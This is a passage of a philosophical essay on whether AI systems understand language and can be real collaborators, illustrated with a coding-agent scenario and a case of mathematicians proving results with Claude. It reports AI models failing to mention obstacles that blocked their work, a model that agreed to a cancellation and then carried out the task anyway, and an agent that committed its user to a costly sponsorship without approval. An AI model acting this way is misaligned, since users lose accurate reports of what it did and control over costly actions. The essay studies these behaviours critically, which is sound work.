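*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) also locates meaning in the human user, but its argument does not depend on what happens inside a model. Fenoglio draws on Wittgenstein and on Robert Brandom, who holds that making an assertion means taking on a commitment that others can challenge and ask the speaker to justify. When a person uses a language model, only the person does any of this. The reader decides whether an output is correct and answers for the consequences of acting on it, and an output that nobody reads has no standing. Fenoglio argues that a more capable model would make this division of roles easier to forget but would not change it.

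Fenoglio's criterion is the position a system occupies among people who hold one another to account, so test results cannot refute his claim. As he writes, "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion." He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. Evidence of that would come from laws and contracts.

This is convincing as an account of responsibility. If the doctor acts on a model's mistaken diagnosis, she and her hospital will have to answer for it. But it has awkward consequences as an account of meaning. Agents now send messages to other agents, which act on them before any person has read them. If one agent instructs another to delete a file, and the second deletes that file, it seems strange to say that the instruction had no meaning until a person read the log. Understanding also doesn't require a position in the practice,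 since a spectator can fully understand a chess game without being allowed to make a move.

### A world or the world

M. Beatrice Fazi gives models much more credit, arguing that they produce real language through "synthesis" in a 2024 article that Denson quotes at length in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*. She takes the term from Immanuel Kant, who used it for the mind's combining of separate representations into one whole. In her account, a model combines fragments of text into an organised system of relations. Fazi thinks this system does not refer to anything outside itself, because the model has no senses. It is "not the world as such but a world". For example, a model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

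Denson agrees that models synthesise real language but objects to the idea of a separate world. The objection draws on Donald Davidson's 1974 argument against the idea that different peoples or periods might have conceptual schemes so different that they live in different worlds. Davidson argued that we can recognise something as a language only if we can translate much of it, and that translation requires broad agreement about what there is to talk about. If we could translate nothing that someone uttered, we would have no reason to think they were speaking.

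Language models are easy to understand and translate well. When a model invents a court case, people can identify the mistake only because they take most of its other sentences to be about the courts, judges and laws they already know. Denson concludes that a model's words are about the world we all share, though only indirectly, through what the people who wrote its training texts perceived. Denson expressly denies that this puts humans and machines on the same footing.

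Denson is right that ordinary uses of a model would be hard to explain if its words were about a private world. If its "Manhattan" were a place in that world, it would be a remarkable coincidence that its directions worked on the real streets. But Davidson's argument is mainly about what interpreters have to assume. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept that readers must treat the output as being about the shared world and still call this a useful pretence. To show that the output really is about the shared world, Denson needs the historical link through the training texts, which is close to what Mandelkern and Linzen propose.

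Observations can reveal local mismatches, such as a concept in a model that corresponds to no human one, or nonexistent streets in a network's map of a city. If Davidson is right, nothing could count as evidence of a completely separate world, because we would not recognise its contents as language.

### Consciousness

Consciousness is a separate requirement from contact with the world, because a system could be well connected to the world and have no experiences. Searle's 1980 argument did not rely on consciousness. He mentioned it alongside intentionality as something a different chemistry might produce, but he objected to programs because their symbols lack meaning. By 2010, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he was describing the argument as a proof that a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The original argument does not directly support adding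 consciousness.

In a debate quoted by Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, the mathematician Roger Penrose says that understanding, as people normally use the word, requires some awareness. An example from the philosopher Galen Strawson helps explain the appeal of this view. When a French speaker and someone who knows no French listen to the same news broadcast in French, they hear the same sounds but have very different experiences, and the difference seems to be that one of them understands. Similarly, a student can check every line of a mathematical proof, find no mistake and still not see why the theorem is true. When the student finally sees it, something changes in their experience, and that is when people say the student has understood.

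However, the experience of understanding may be an effect of understanding rather than part of it. A student who finally sees why a theorem is true can usually do new things too, such as reconstruct the proof or adapt it to another problem. The feeling can also occur without the understanding, as in Rozenblit and Keil's study of familiar mechanisms. A French speaker in dreamless sleep still understands French, in the sense of having the ability. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience can accept this last point and say that only the *act* of grasping something has to be conscious.

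Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that meaning has a structure of its own, whether or not anyone experiences it. Their example is the mathematical group, a set with an operation that obeys certain rules. Évariste Galois and other mathematicians consciously worked out the idea, but groups also had many properties that nobody had thought of until later mathematicians discovered them. They hold that a language model can respond to this kind of structure without experience, and that this is genuine understanding. The example shows that facts about groups don't depend on anyone's awareness of them, but not that those facts can be grasped without awareness, which is the point in dispute. Their better evidence is that models do respond to such structure, which supports understanding in the sense of ability or internal models.

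To avoid the problem, Nonzero suggests defining understanding as processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people have the experience of understanding. Researchers could begin to test whether a system meets this definition, but they know too little about brains to say which similarities matter. Someone who believes that the experience is essential to understanding will object that the definition leaves it out.

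Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness would not be enough for understanding. The paper's example is a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs. The copier is conscious and acting on purpose, and an Egyptologist could read the result, but the signs mean nothing to the copier. Krzanowski concludes that even a conscious language model might produce sentences it did not understand.

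The conclusion is correct, and Searle's room already illustrated it, since the person in the room is conscious too. Discovering consciousness in a model would therefore not settle whether the model understands. Strawson's kind of case is unaffected, because the copier lacks the particular experience of reading the signs with understanding.

Krzanowski thinks the copier lacks a commitment to the truth of what the signs express, and sensitivity to errors and reasons. He denies that present models have these, and argues that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would be just as fluent as one trained on meaningful text. It might be as fluent, but it would be less capable, because it could not identify where the coin was at the end of a story or find a counterexample to a conjecture. Researchers can also test sensitivity to errors and reasons by giving a model evidence against its answer and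 checking whether it changes the answer in response to good reasons but not bad ones.

Consciousness is much harder to test in a machine, but experiments on people could show how much they can comprehend without being aware of it. If they can comprehend a great deal this way, the claim that comprehension depends on awareness would be harder to defend. Penrose's claim about the ordinary use of "understand" is easier to check, since researchers could survey people on whether they would apply the word to something they believed had no experiences.

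## What it takes to be a collaborator

Collaborating means acting together with someone. The main accounts of acting together are mostly about what people intend, how they respond to each other and what they owe each other. They contain little about expertise or consciousness.

### Tools, delegates and partners

A programmer named Ruth, whose online shop has charged some customers twice, could use a coding agent to help fix the bug in different ways. If she has the agent list every place in the code that handles payments and then fixes the bug herself, she is using it as a tool. If she tells it to fix the bug and leaves it to work alone, she has delegated the job, because she sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. If they both work on the fix all afternoon, and each changes course in response to the other, they at least appear to be acting together.

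Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a paper on legal liability for harm done by agents, defines collaboration differently. Yao includes cases where a person sets a goal and an agent works out how to reach it. "Delegation" seems the better word for this, since Yao compares it to hiring an independent contractor, and someone who hires a plumber and leaves the house is not mending the pipe with the plumber. But Yao is right to classify the steps of an interaction rather than the whole. Ruth might use the agent as a tool at one o'clock, work alongside it at three, and then leave it to finish while she takes a phone call.

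A system can lead the work and improve the results without being a partner, as a satnav does when it directs a driver. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual roles by having GPT-4o run the work and call on people for preferences, ideas or permission. The 32 participants planned trips or outlined stories, with better results than when the people led.

### Bratman, Gilbert and Tomasello

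The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a case from John Searle in which people scattered around a park all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. They are not acting together, even if they avoid bumping into one another. If a dance company performed the same movements, its members would be acting together. Searle concluded that the difference lies in what the people intend.

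Michael Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds the difference out of ordinary individual intentions. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. (Throwing the other person into the boot of the car would not count.)
3. Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together, and that they respond to each other along the way.
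4. Each will keep the intention as long as the other does, other things being equal.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

The third condition matters when two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Unless they are willing to settle on plans that fit, they do not share an intention to paint it. The conditions also give each person a reason to help. If one traveller cannot manage the luggage, the other has to do something about it, because the trip they intend includes both of them. In 1992 Bratman used the term "shared cooperative activity" for joint action that involves mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to supporting each other. The 2022 lecture presents its five conditions as sufficient for acting together but leaves open whether they are necessary.

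Margaret Gilbert thinks this leaves out what people owe each other. In her example, Jack and Sue are walking together, and Jack goes so fast that Sue cannot keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, but a stranger walking the same way would not be. Gilbert concludes that Jack and Sue have a "joint commitment". Each owes it to the other to do their part, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. Bratman replies that a string quartet could play beautifully even if every member insisted that they had no obligations to one another. Many philosophers also think the rule that nobody can withdraw without the others' agreement is too strict.

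The psychologist Michael Tomasello studies how the ability to collaborate develops in children and how it evolved. In his account, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises, partners have a joint goal and both know that they share it. Each has a role and a point of view, and each tells the other things that will help. For example, when two people carry a sofa downstairs, the one walking backwards cannot see the steps, so the other counts them aloud. Tomasello calls the capacity to work together in this way "shared intentionality" and holds that only humans have it, though some researchers think chimpanzees and orangutans do too.

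### The repair, step by step

The agent reads the shop's code and finds the cause of the double charges. When the bank is slow to answer, the program treats the payment as failed and sends it again. The agent suggests attaching a unique number to each payment so that the bank can recognise a repeat, which would mean adding a column to the shop's database. Ruth tells the agent that nobody may change the database before Friday. The agent then suggests using the order number instead, which the shop already stores.

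In one sense the agent clearly has a goal. Bratman explains a plan by its function. Someone who plans to visit Boston has to find a way of getting there, rules out a ticket to Paris for the same dates, and does not keep reconsidering the trip without new information. The aim of stopping the double charges has a similar function here. It leads the agent to look for a cause, persists after the first proposal fails, and together with Ruth's restriction rules out some repairs.

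It is less clear that the agent aims for *the two of them* to repair the fault. Suppose Ruth wants to write the new code herself because she will have to maintain it. An agent that aimed only at working code would write it anyway, whereas one that aimed at a joint repair would explain the problem and let her write the code. Ruth must also intend a joint repair. If she would be equally happy for the agent to do everything without her, she does not have the intention that Bratman describes.

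The agent adjusted to Ruth when she mentioned the database, and she adjusted to it by accepting the order number. But she had to tell it about the restriction. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) describes many current agents as assistants that respond to instructions and do not actively work out what their partner intends as the work goes on. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired agents that had different attitudes to risk and had them make repeated joint decisions in a task that people had done before. The agents moved towards their partners' choices, as people do, but showed little sign of adjusting *because* the partner had adjusted. Ruth's agent might behave differently with a person than these agents did with each other. Still, the experiment shows that a compromise is weak evidence of mutual responsiveness, because each side may have moved towards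 the other's choices without responding to the other's adjustments.

A responsive partner sometimes has to refuse. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of a guide dog that will not step into the road when a car is coming, even if its handler tells it to. A more demanding case is a guide robot that could safely take the next turn but recognises that the route leads to a dangerous crossing and suggests another way. If Ruth asks the agent to make the program wait longer for the bank, the change will do no harm today, but it will hide the fault until the bank has a very slow day. A good partner would tell her this before making the change.

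At three o'clock Ruth is stuck. She cannot reproduce the fault on her own computer because the bank's test system always answers at once. The agent writes a small stand-in for the bank that waits thirty seconds before replying, and the double charge appears. This is the programmer's equivalent of helping with the luggage. But the agent can offer this help only if the surrounding program passes it some sign that Ruth is having trouble. A colleague at the next desk would hear her sigh, while an agent that receives only her messages and certain files may get no indication that anything is wrong.

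### Obstacles that nobody mentions

At four o'clock the agent tries to run the tests that make trial payments, but it cannot because the file with the password for the test bank is missing. If it tells Ruth, she can probably find the file in a minute. If it writes only that the repair is complete, she will assume that the tests passed and may release untested code.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported omissions of this kind in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

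The result shows that a newer model can be a worse partner in one respect while it improves in others, though it does not mean that the new models usually hide obstacles. OpenAI had reported, for example, that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within permitted limits. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But staying within limits is a different quality from reporting accurately, because an agent could respect every limit that Ruth sets and still leave her with a false impression of what it had done.

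The added instructions helped a lot, which suggests that the models can often recognise and report an obstacle but do not reliably do so by default. People would think poorly of a programmer who had to be told to mention that the tests had not run, although many workplaces do have rules about this.

### Who can release an agent from a promise

Suppose the agent has promised Ruth to run all the tests once she finishes her part of the code. While she is away, her colleague Tom writes in the team's chat, "Don't bother with the tests." On Gilbert's account, the agent owes the tests to Ruth, so Tom cannot cancel them.

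*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on cases where an assistant in a workplace chat had promised someone to do a task when some condition was met, such as booking a room once the agenda was final. Then somebody cancelled the request: the person who had asked, someone that person had named to decide, another colleague, a manager or a bot. The main results come from 1,080 scripted episodes, half of which included a short company policy on who may cancel a request.

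Without the policy, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol abandoned the task in 83% of runs when a colleague with no right to cancel told it directly to stop. The policy made a large difference:

| What gpt-6.1-sol did | Without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the task without asking, after someone with no right to cancel spoke up | 28% | 1% |
| Checked with the person owed when a colleague reported that they had cancelled | 44% | 100% |
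| Told the person owed that their chosen deputy had cancelled | 0% | 88% |
| Handled the case correctly in every respect | 50% | 81% |

The 28% is lower than the 83% because it also covers hints and messages from bots, after which the model usually checked first. Without a policy, the model usually dropped the task when any person told it directly to stop, but it rarely restarted a cancelled task because a colleague said to go ahead (8% of runs). Dropping tasks this easily is reasonable for a general assistant but poor behavior for someone who has made a promise. Many human assistants would also take a colleague's word, so a conscientious employee who knows the rules is a better comparison. When given the policy, the model came fairly close to that standard.

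Keeping a promise is still different from being *held* to it. If the agent skips the tests, Ruth can rebuke it, and it will probably apologise and run them. But it loses nothing from the rebuke, and she cannot make it bear the consequences of a bad release. She and her employer will have to deal with the angry customers, and perhaps with the company that sold them the agent.

Gilbert's account also requires Ruth to have obligations to the agent. If she had been working with a human colleague and went home at three without a word, that colleague could fairly complain. Hardly anyone would think she wronged the agent by closing her laptop. Anyone who argues that she did would need to show that the agent has interests or a standing of its own, and good work on the repair does not show that.

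### Keeping track of what both sides know

Collaborators also need common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation mutually take for granted and keep up to date. By half past two, Ruth and the agent should both take for granted that the database is off limits. Researchers often call building common ground "grounding", but it has little to do with the symbol grounding problem.

Two studies from 2025 found models weak at this. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues compared people's conversations with each other to their conversations with models. The models were a third as likely as people to ask for clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make follow-up requests, and early misunderstandings predicted later breakdowns in the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete task instructions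 into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. Performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received all the instructions at once. The models tended to guess at the missing details, attempt a full answer too early and then rely on it even when later messages contradicted it. Similarly, an agent that had already built its repair around a new database column might keep the column after Ruth ruled it out.

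Those models are now old. The experiment by Wei and colleagues gives a more recent, though narrower, picture, because it included runs in which the person who had asked for the task cancelled it. When there was no policy, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, carried out the task anyway in 69% of these runs. It would politely acknowledge the cancellation and agree not to do the task, then do it a few turns later. Under the same conditions, gpt-6.1-sol never did this, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna did it in 8% of runs. Oddly, gpt-6-luna's rate rose to 36% when the policy was present. Some models therefore still fail to keep common ground up to date, but the failure rate varies greatly between models.

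Long sessions are also difficult because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window filled up, coding agents used to replace the earlier part of the session with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary could leave out details such as why an attempted repair had failed. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can now keep notes that carry over from one window to the next. Human teams rely on notes for the same reason, and in both cases the notes help only if they include the right details. If the agent recorded that it had dropped the database column but not why, it might well suggest the column again later.

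### Does the agent intend anything?

So far the agent has behaved much like a partner, with some lapses. But people who deny that it is one usually think it has no intentions, and coordinated behaviour alone does not prove them wrong. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that had separate tasks but could use the same file store, though nobody presented it to them as shared. When the file list showed something another agent had written, they read it in 213 of 215 runs, and in 280 of 286 runs of a second version of the experiment. Leaving results for others to find could depend on an ordinary workflow instruction. Without that instruction, three quarters of the GPT-6 Astra agents that found the store empty never put their own results in it. The agents coordinated, but the experiment did not require or establish any intention to do so, and in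 this respect they may have been like the people running for shelter.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions according to two philosophical theories. One is interpretationism, which says a system has these states if they best explain what it does. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. The agent's stand-in for the bank makes sense if the agent wants to stop the double charges and believes that slow replies cause them.

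Coding agents are the best evidence on this side. They break a task into smaller ones, write and test code in many files, and try something else when a plan fails. Many write out a list of steps and then follow it. But Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt:

- The agent's goals come from the user's instructions.
- Each session starts from nothing, so the agent has no beliefs that last and accumulate.
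- Raphaël Millière has argued that posttraining produces only shallow tendencies, which vary with the prompt, and no real deliberation about what to do.
- Pretraining, posttraining, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions all shape what the agent does, with no clear order of priority among them.

The first two reasons are weak when applied to collaboration. Employees also get many of their goals from someone else, and Bratman allows that people can act together for quite different reasons. As for memory, an intention to repair a fault this afternoon only has to last until the evening, and some agents now keep notes from one session to the next. The other two reasons matter more, because a mixture of competing tendencies might work well for hours and then fail when someone phrases a request differently.

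Goldstein and Levinstein consider this kind of instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They reply that each session may produce a separate agent whose aims are stable for that session, or that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different behaviour. The first reply would suit Ruth, since she needs a partner only for the afternoon. The second would worry her, because an agent that aimed to please her would have a reason not to mention the missing password file.

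The other theory, representationalism, requires internal states that stand for something and play the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think this will be easier to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. They might, for example, find a state that stands for the ban on database changes, remove it, and see whether the agent starts proposing such changes again. For now, Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have desires and intentions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more confident, arguing that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

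On a rival view, the model is playing a character. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds set out this view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) and illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. The model says it has thought of an object, and the user tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the model names something that fits its earlier answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. A person playing honestly would have chosen one object at the start, but the model apparently hadn't and was only producing what such a player might say. Similarly, when a model says "I'll run the tests when you've finished", it may only be producing what a helpful programmer would say.

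This is a good description of a chatbot that improvises its answers, but it fits a coding agent less well. Once the agent has written "use the order number" in its list of steps, the list becomes part of its input and constrains what it does next, so from then on it has a settled plan, at least in writing. Its actions are also real. Unlike an actor playing a surgeon, who cures nobody, an agent playing a programmer can actually repair the code. Shanahan and colleagues similarly point out that a character with access to tools can do real damage. The role-play view therefore gives Ruth more reason to doubt the agent's sincerity than its usefulness, and her practical question is whether it will stay in character until the work is done.

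### Full partner, functional partner or illusion

Few writers defend the claim that current AI systems are collaborators in the full sense. Ackerman (2025) comes close in *The Workflow as Medium*, which describes making two graphic novellas with a group of AI systems. Ackerman calls the systems teammates and collaborators that gave strategic advice and sometimes took the lead on tactics. But Ackerman kept the final say on ethical and creative questions, and had to make some of the systems act as hostile critics because they were otherwise too agreeable.

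A stronger argument for the full claim starts from Bratman. His conditions do not include consciousness or obligations, and Ruth's agent arguably meets several of them, since it pursues a goal, adapts its plans to hers and helps her when she is stuck. If interpretationism is true and the agent's behaviour is stable enough, it also has intentions. But Bratman developed the theory mainly for small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else, whereas Ruth can set the agent's goal, overrule it and switch it off. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object to the word "collaboration" on similar grounds, because it assumes the parties have a similar status or at least behave as if they do. A junior programmer also takes orders, but can argue with the boss as a fellow employee, or resign.

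In *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate*, Yan (2025) proposes a compromise for education. AI can be a *functional* collaborator, meaning that it successfully does what collaborators observably do, such as taking turns, offering other points of view and contributing to a shared task. Yan argues that it cannot be an authentic collaborator because it lacks consciousness and cannot truly share a mental state with anyone. The distinction is useful, but Yan's reasons are questionable. Yan relies partly on Searle's Chinese room to deny authenticity, but that argument does not establish that a model lacks understanding. Yan also ties functional collaboration to a good outcome, although people often collaborate and fail.

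At the highest of Yan's four levels, an AI system might join a group of students, pass as an ordinary member and hold back from leading so that the others learn to lead. It could do everything a good group member does, but the students would not know what they were working with or what it was really trying to do, so Bratman's requirement that everything be out in the open would not be met. A system can therefore get better at performing a collaborator's functions while moving further from sharing an activity with anyone.

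Yao's verdict is harsher. In Yao's view, agents create a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Two parties act jointly only if they meet five conditions drawn from Bratman, including a shared intention and common knowledge of it.
2. Current AI systems do not form such intentions, have no commitments of the relevant kind and cannot take part in common knowledge.
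3. Their behaviour nevertheless looks like responsiveness, fitting plans and persistence, so users trust them as competent partners and check them less.
4. Therefore users believe that they are in a shared plan when they are not, and harm can follow when the agent departs from what they wanted.

One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

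The third step describes a real danger, but the first two have much weaker support. Bratman's 2022 lecture presents the conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so two parties may fail one of them and still be acting together. For the second step, Yao cites a 2004 paper, written long before agents of this kind existed, whereas Goldstein and Levinstein weighed recent evidence and found the matter open. The Davos case does not support the word "illusion" either. A human assistant could also have exceeded their instructions, and people would say that the assistant had gone beyond the plan, not that no plan had existed.

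Yao's legal proposals do not depend on whether an agent counts as a collaborator. One would require an agent to describe any costly, irreversible or legally significant step and get the user's approval before taking it. Ruth's agent, for example, should ask before it installs the repaired program in the live shop.

Yan's "functional collaborator" fits the afternoon best of the three verdicts, though not for Yan's reason. The agent's responsiveness and help are real enough to affect the work, so "illusion" goes too far. The clearest difference from a human partner is that authority and obligation run in only one direction. The evidence doesn't settle whether the agent has intentions.

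### Toddlers and string quartets

Strict conditions for collaboration exclude some people too. In 2005 the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen pointed out that young children play and build things together before they can think about other people's beliefs and intentions as Bratman's conditions seem to require. A year later, Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Michael Tomasello reported that when an adult suddenly stopped taking part in a game, children of 18 and 24 months often tried to get the adult to join in again, which suggests that they saw it as a game for two. Some adult teams would also fail the conditions, such as a removal crew whose members each do only what the foreman says and don't care whether the others finish.

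Bratman responds to the objection that the conditions are too demanding by saying that people don't have to think explicitly about one another's intentions. It can be enough that they tend to keep track of what the other is trying to do, respond to it, and react with something like "oh darn it!" when they have let the other down. He adds that other psychological mechanisms could serve the same function.

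This account includes toddlers, but it also makes it harder to exclude agents by definition. If a tendency to track and support a partner's plans is enough in a child, requiring explicit thoughts about "us" from a machine would be arbitrary. The agent would still have to show the tendency reliably, and the unmentioned obstacles and forgotten cancellations are evidence about whether it does. A toddler who wanders off in the middle of a game is also a poor partner, but adults expect her to learn, and they begin to hold her to her part long before she can fully understand her obligations.

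## A documented case: mathematicians working with Claude

Ruth and her coding agent are invented. A real and much harder case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, four months after using Claude to refute the Jacobian conjecture. Alpöge writes about the model much as people write about colleagues. In July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked his "other close friend fable" for working during the World Cup final. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement on the new proof, in which he writes that he and Claude "have had a great time together".

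In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at points on one vertical line in the plane of complex numbers, apart from some well-understood exceptions. His hypothesis can also be stated without complex numbers, using a sum that includes the logarithm of p for every power of a prime p up to X. For X = 10, the sum is 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7, or about 7.8. The sum is roughly X, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the gap between the two never grows much faster than the square root of X. When X is a million, the sum is about 999,587, so the gap is about 413, while the square root is 1,000.

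### Who did what

Mathematicians proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems long ago. One proof uses a method due to Sergei Stepanov. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated root, just as (x − 3)² has 3 as a root twice. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repetitions. If it vanishes m times at each of N solutions, then N × m is at most d, so N is at most d/m, and more repetitions give a better bound. The method detects repetitions by differentiating the polynomial, but it does not carry over to ordinary primes because there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

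Alpöge had been trying to combine two different ideas that worked together in a simpler "toy setting". He "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting", and the ideas there "led us to examine" chains of theta lifts, constructions that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link in the chain imitates one repetition of a root. Claude then proposed that the chain have √X links for a sum up to X, so a sum up to a million would have a thousand links. Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish mathematicians, though he adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" He reports tens of such moments and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

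Even this account leaves some of the credit unclear. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) thinks Alpöge credits Claude with both the chain and its length, but the phrase "led us to examine" doesn't settle which of them thought of the chain first. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a related announcement by OpenAI, so part of the starting point came from elsewhere.

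The evidence that the proof is correct is far stronger than the evidence for how they found it. Alpöge released the proof in Lean so that computers could check it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, based on dozens of successful compilations and several checkers written by different people. Two more tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is the standard statement of the hypothesis. Sutherland notes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he ran his checks with Claude Code. This isn't circular, because the agent only ran the checkers, which are fixed programs that anyone can run again.

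Alpöge is the main source for how he and Claude produced the proof. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and he announced the proof a day after the company's stock-market debut. Maier reports that he rejects the cynical interpretation of the timing. His job gives him a reason to praise Claude, though as a mathematician he also has a reason to claim the best ideas for himself. His admission that he has not mastered large parts of the argument somewhat hurts his standing as a mathematician, but it also makes Claude look good. Outsiders cannot check his account against the Lean files, which contain no comments and no record of who proposed what.

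### An invitation to try

In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude produced a smaller result about the same function with almost no human direction. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the work began when Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis.

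Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each handle part of a task. Two of them developed the key mathematical ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 looked for new ideas without success, 13 checked arguments and two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". The successful idea combined a recent line of work by four mathematicians with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Claude had subagents search 54 papers to see whether anyone had done this before, and it recommended that a human number theorist check the result. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then checked it.

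Outside mathematicians were impressed. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, James Maynard of Oxford said that the problem had needed a real new idea and that the result seemed to provide one. But he saw no way to settle the hypothesis itself with these methods.

Sumner delegated the work, setting a goal and leaving every mathematical choice to Claude. Bratman's conditions for acting together would require their plans to fit together, but Sumner had no plan of his own. His encouragement looks a little like mutual support, and Anthropic thinks it helped the model get past an early tendency to treat the task as hopeless. But he was not responding to anything in the mathematics, and could have sent the same messages about any problem. Claude also returned with a different theorem from the one he had asked for. He was presumably delighted, but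 people who share a plan would normally discuss such a change first.

The November work began much more like acting together. Alpöge's choice of setting determined what Claude worked on, and Claude's proposals changed what Alpöge thought the argument could be. But a person can do this only while following what the other is doing. By the end, Alpöge no longer followed much of the argument, and his role was closer to Sumner's than to a co-author's. "Collaborator" describes Claude's role well in the early stage and less well near the end, when, by Alpöge's account, Claude did its most impressive work.

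It is unclear whether Claude would have succeeded without Alpöge. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a contrast that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes drew in Quanta Magazine between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work and OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results show that a model can often do without an expert. The nearest thing to a test on the Riemann hypothesis is Sumner's August attempt, in which a model given encouragement but no mathematical guidance failed. That is weak evidence that Alpöge's guidance mattered, because the model he used in the autumn may simply have been better, and nobody has reported giving it to Sumner.

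### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof without a paper. It consists of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of code and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. He said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting such an "unreadable travesty" would be "obviously inappropriate". Three days later he admitted that this number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000. Alpöge added that he could not produce anything readable anyway and that most of the material was probably unnecessary.

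At first, nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". On the day of the announcement, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by how well people had "digested" them. A result about the equations of fluid flow, which had a readable proof, came first, and the Riemann hypothesis came last.

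On the ability account, the evidence that Claude understood the proof is substantial but mixed. Claude extended number theory, and according to Alpöge, its suggestion about √X was the kind of remark that people take as a sign of insight. But the attempt to explain the result in prose failed, which counts against understanding. The proof is also 17 million lines long, almost certainly too long to fit in any model's context window, so each run of the network probably had only part of it as input. Nobody has reported looking inside Claude for a representation of the argument, so we can't yet judge on the model account whether it understood the proof.

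### What number theorists have extracted

Work to digest the proof has gone faster than the size of the files suggested. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Another edition, of 300,000 lines, is meant to be easier to read. As Alpöge had guessed, most of the first version's length came from how he and Claude had produced it rather than from the theorems.

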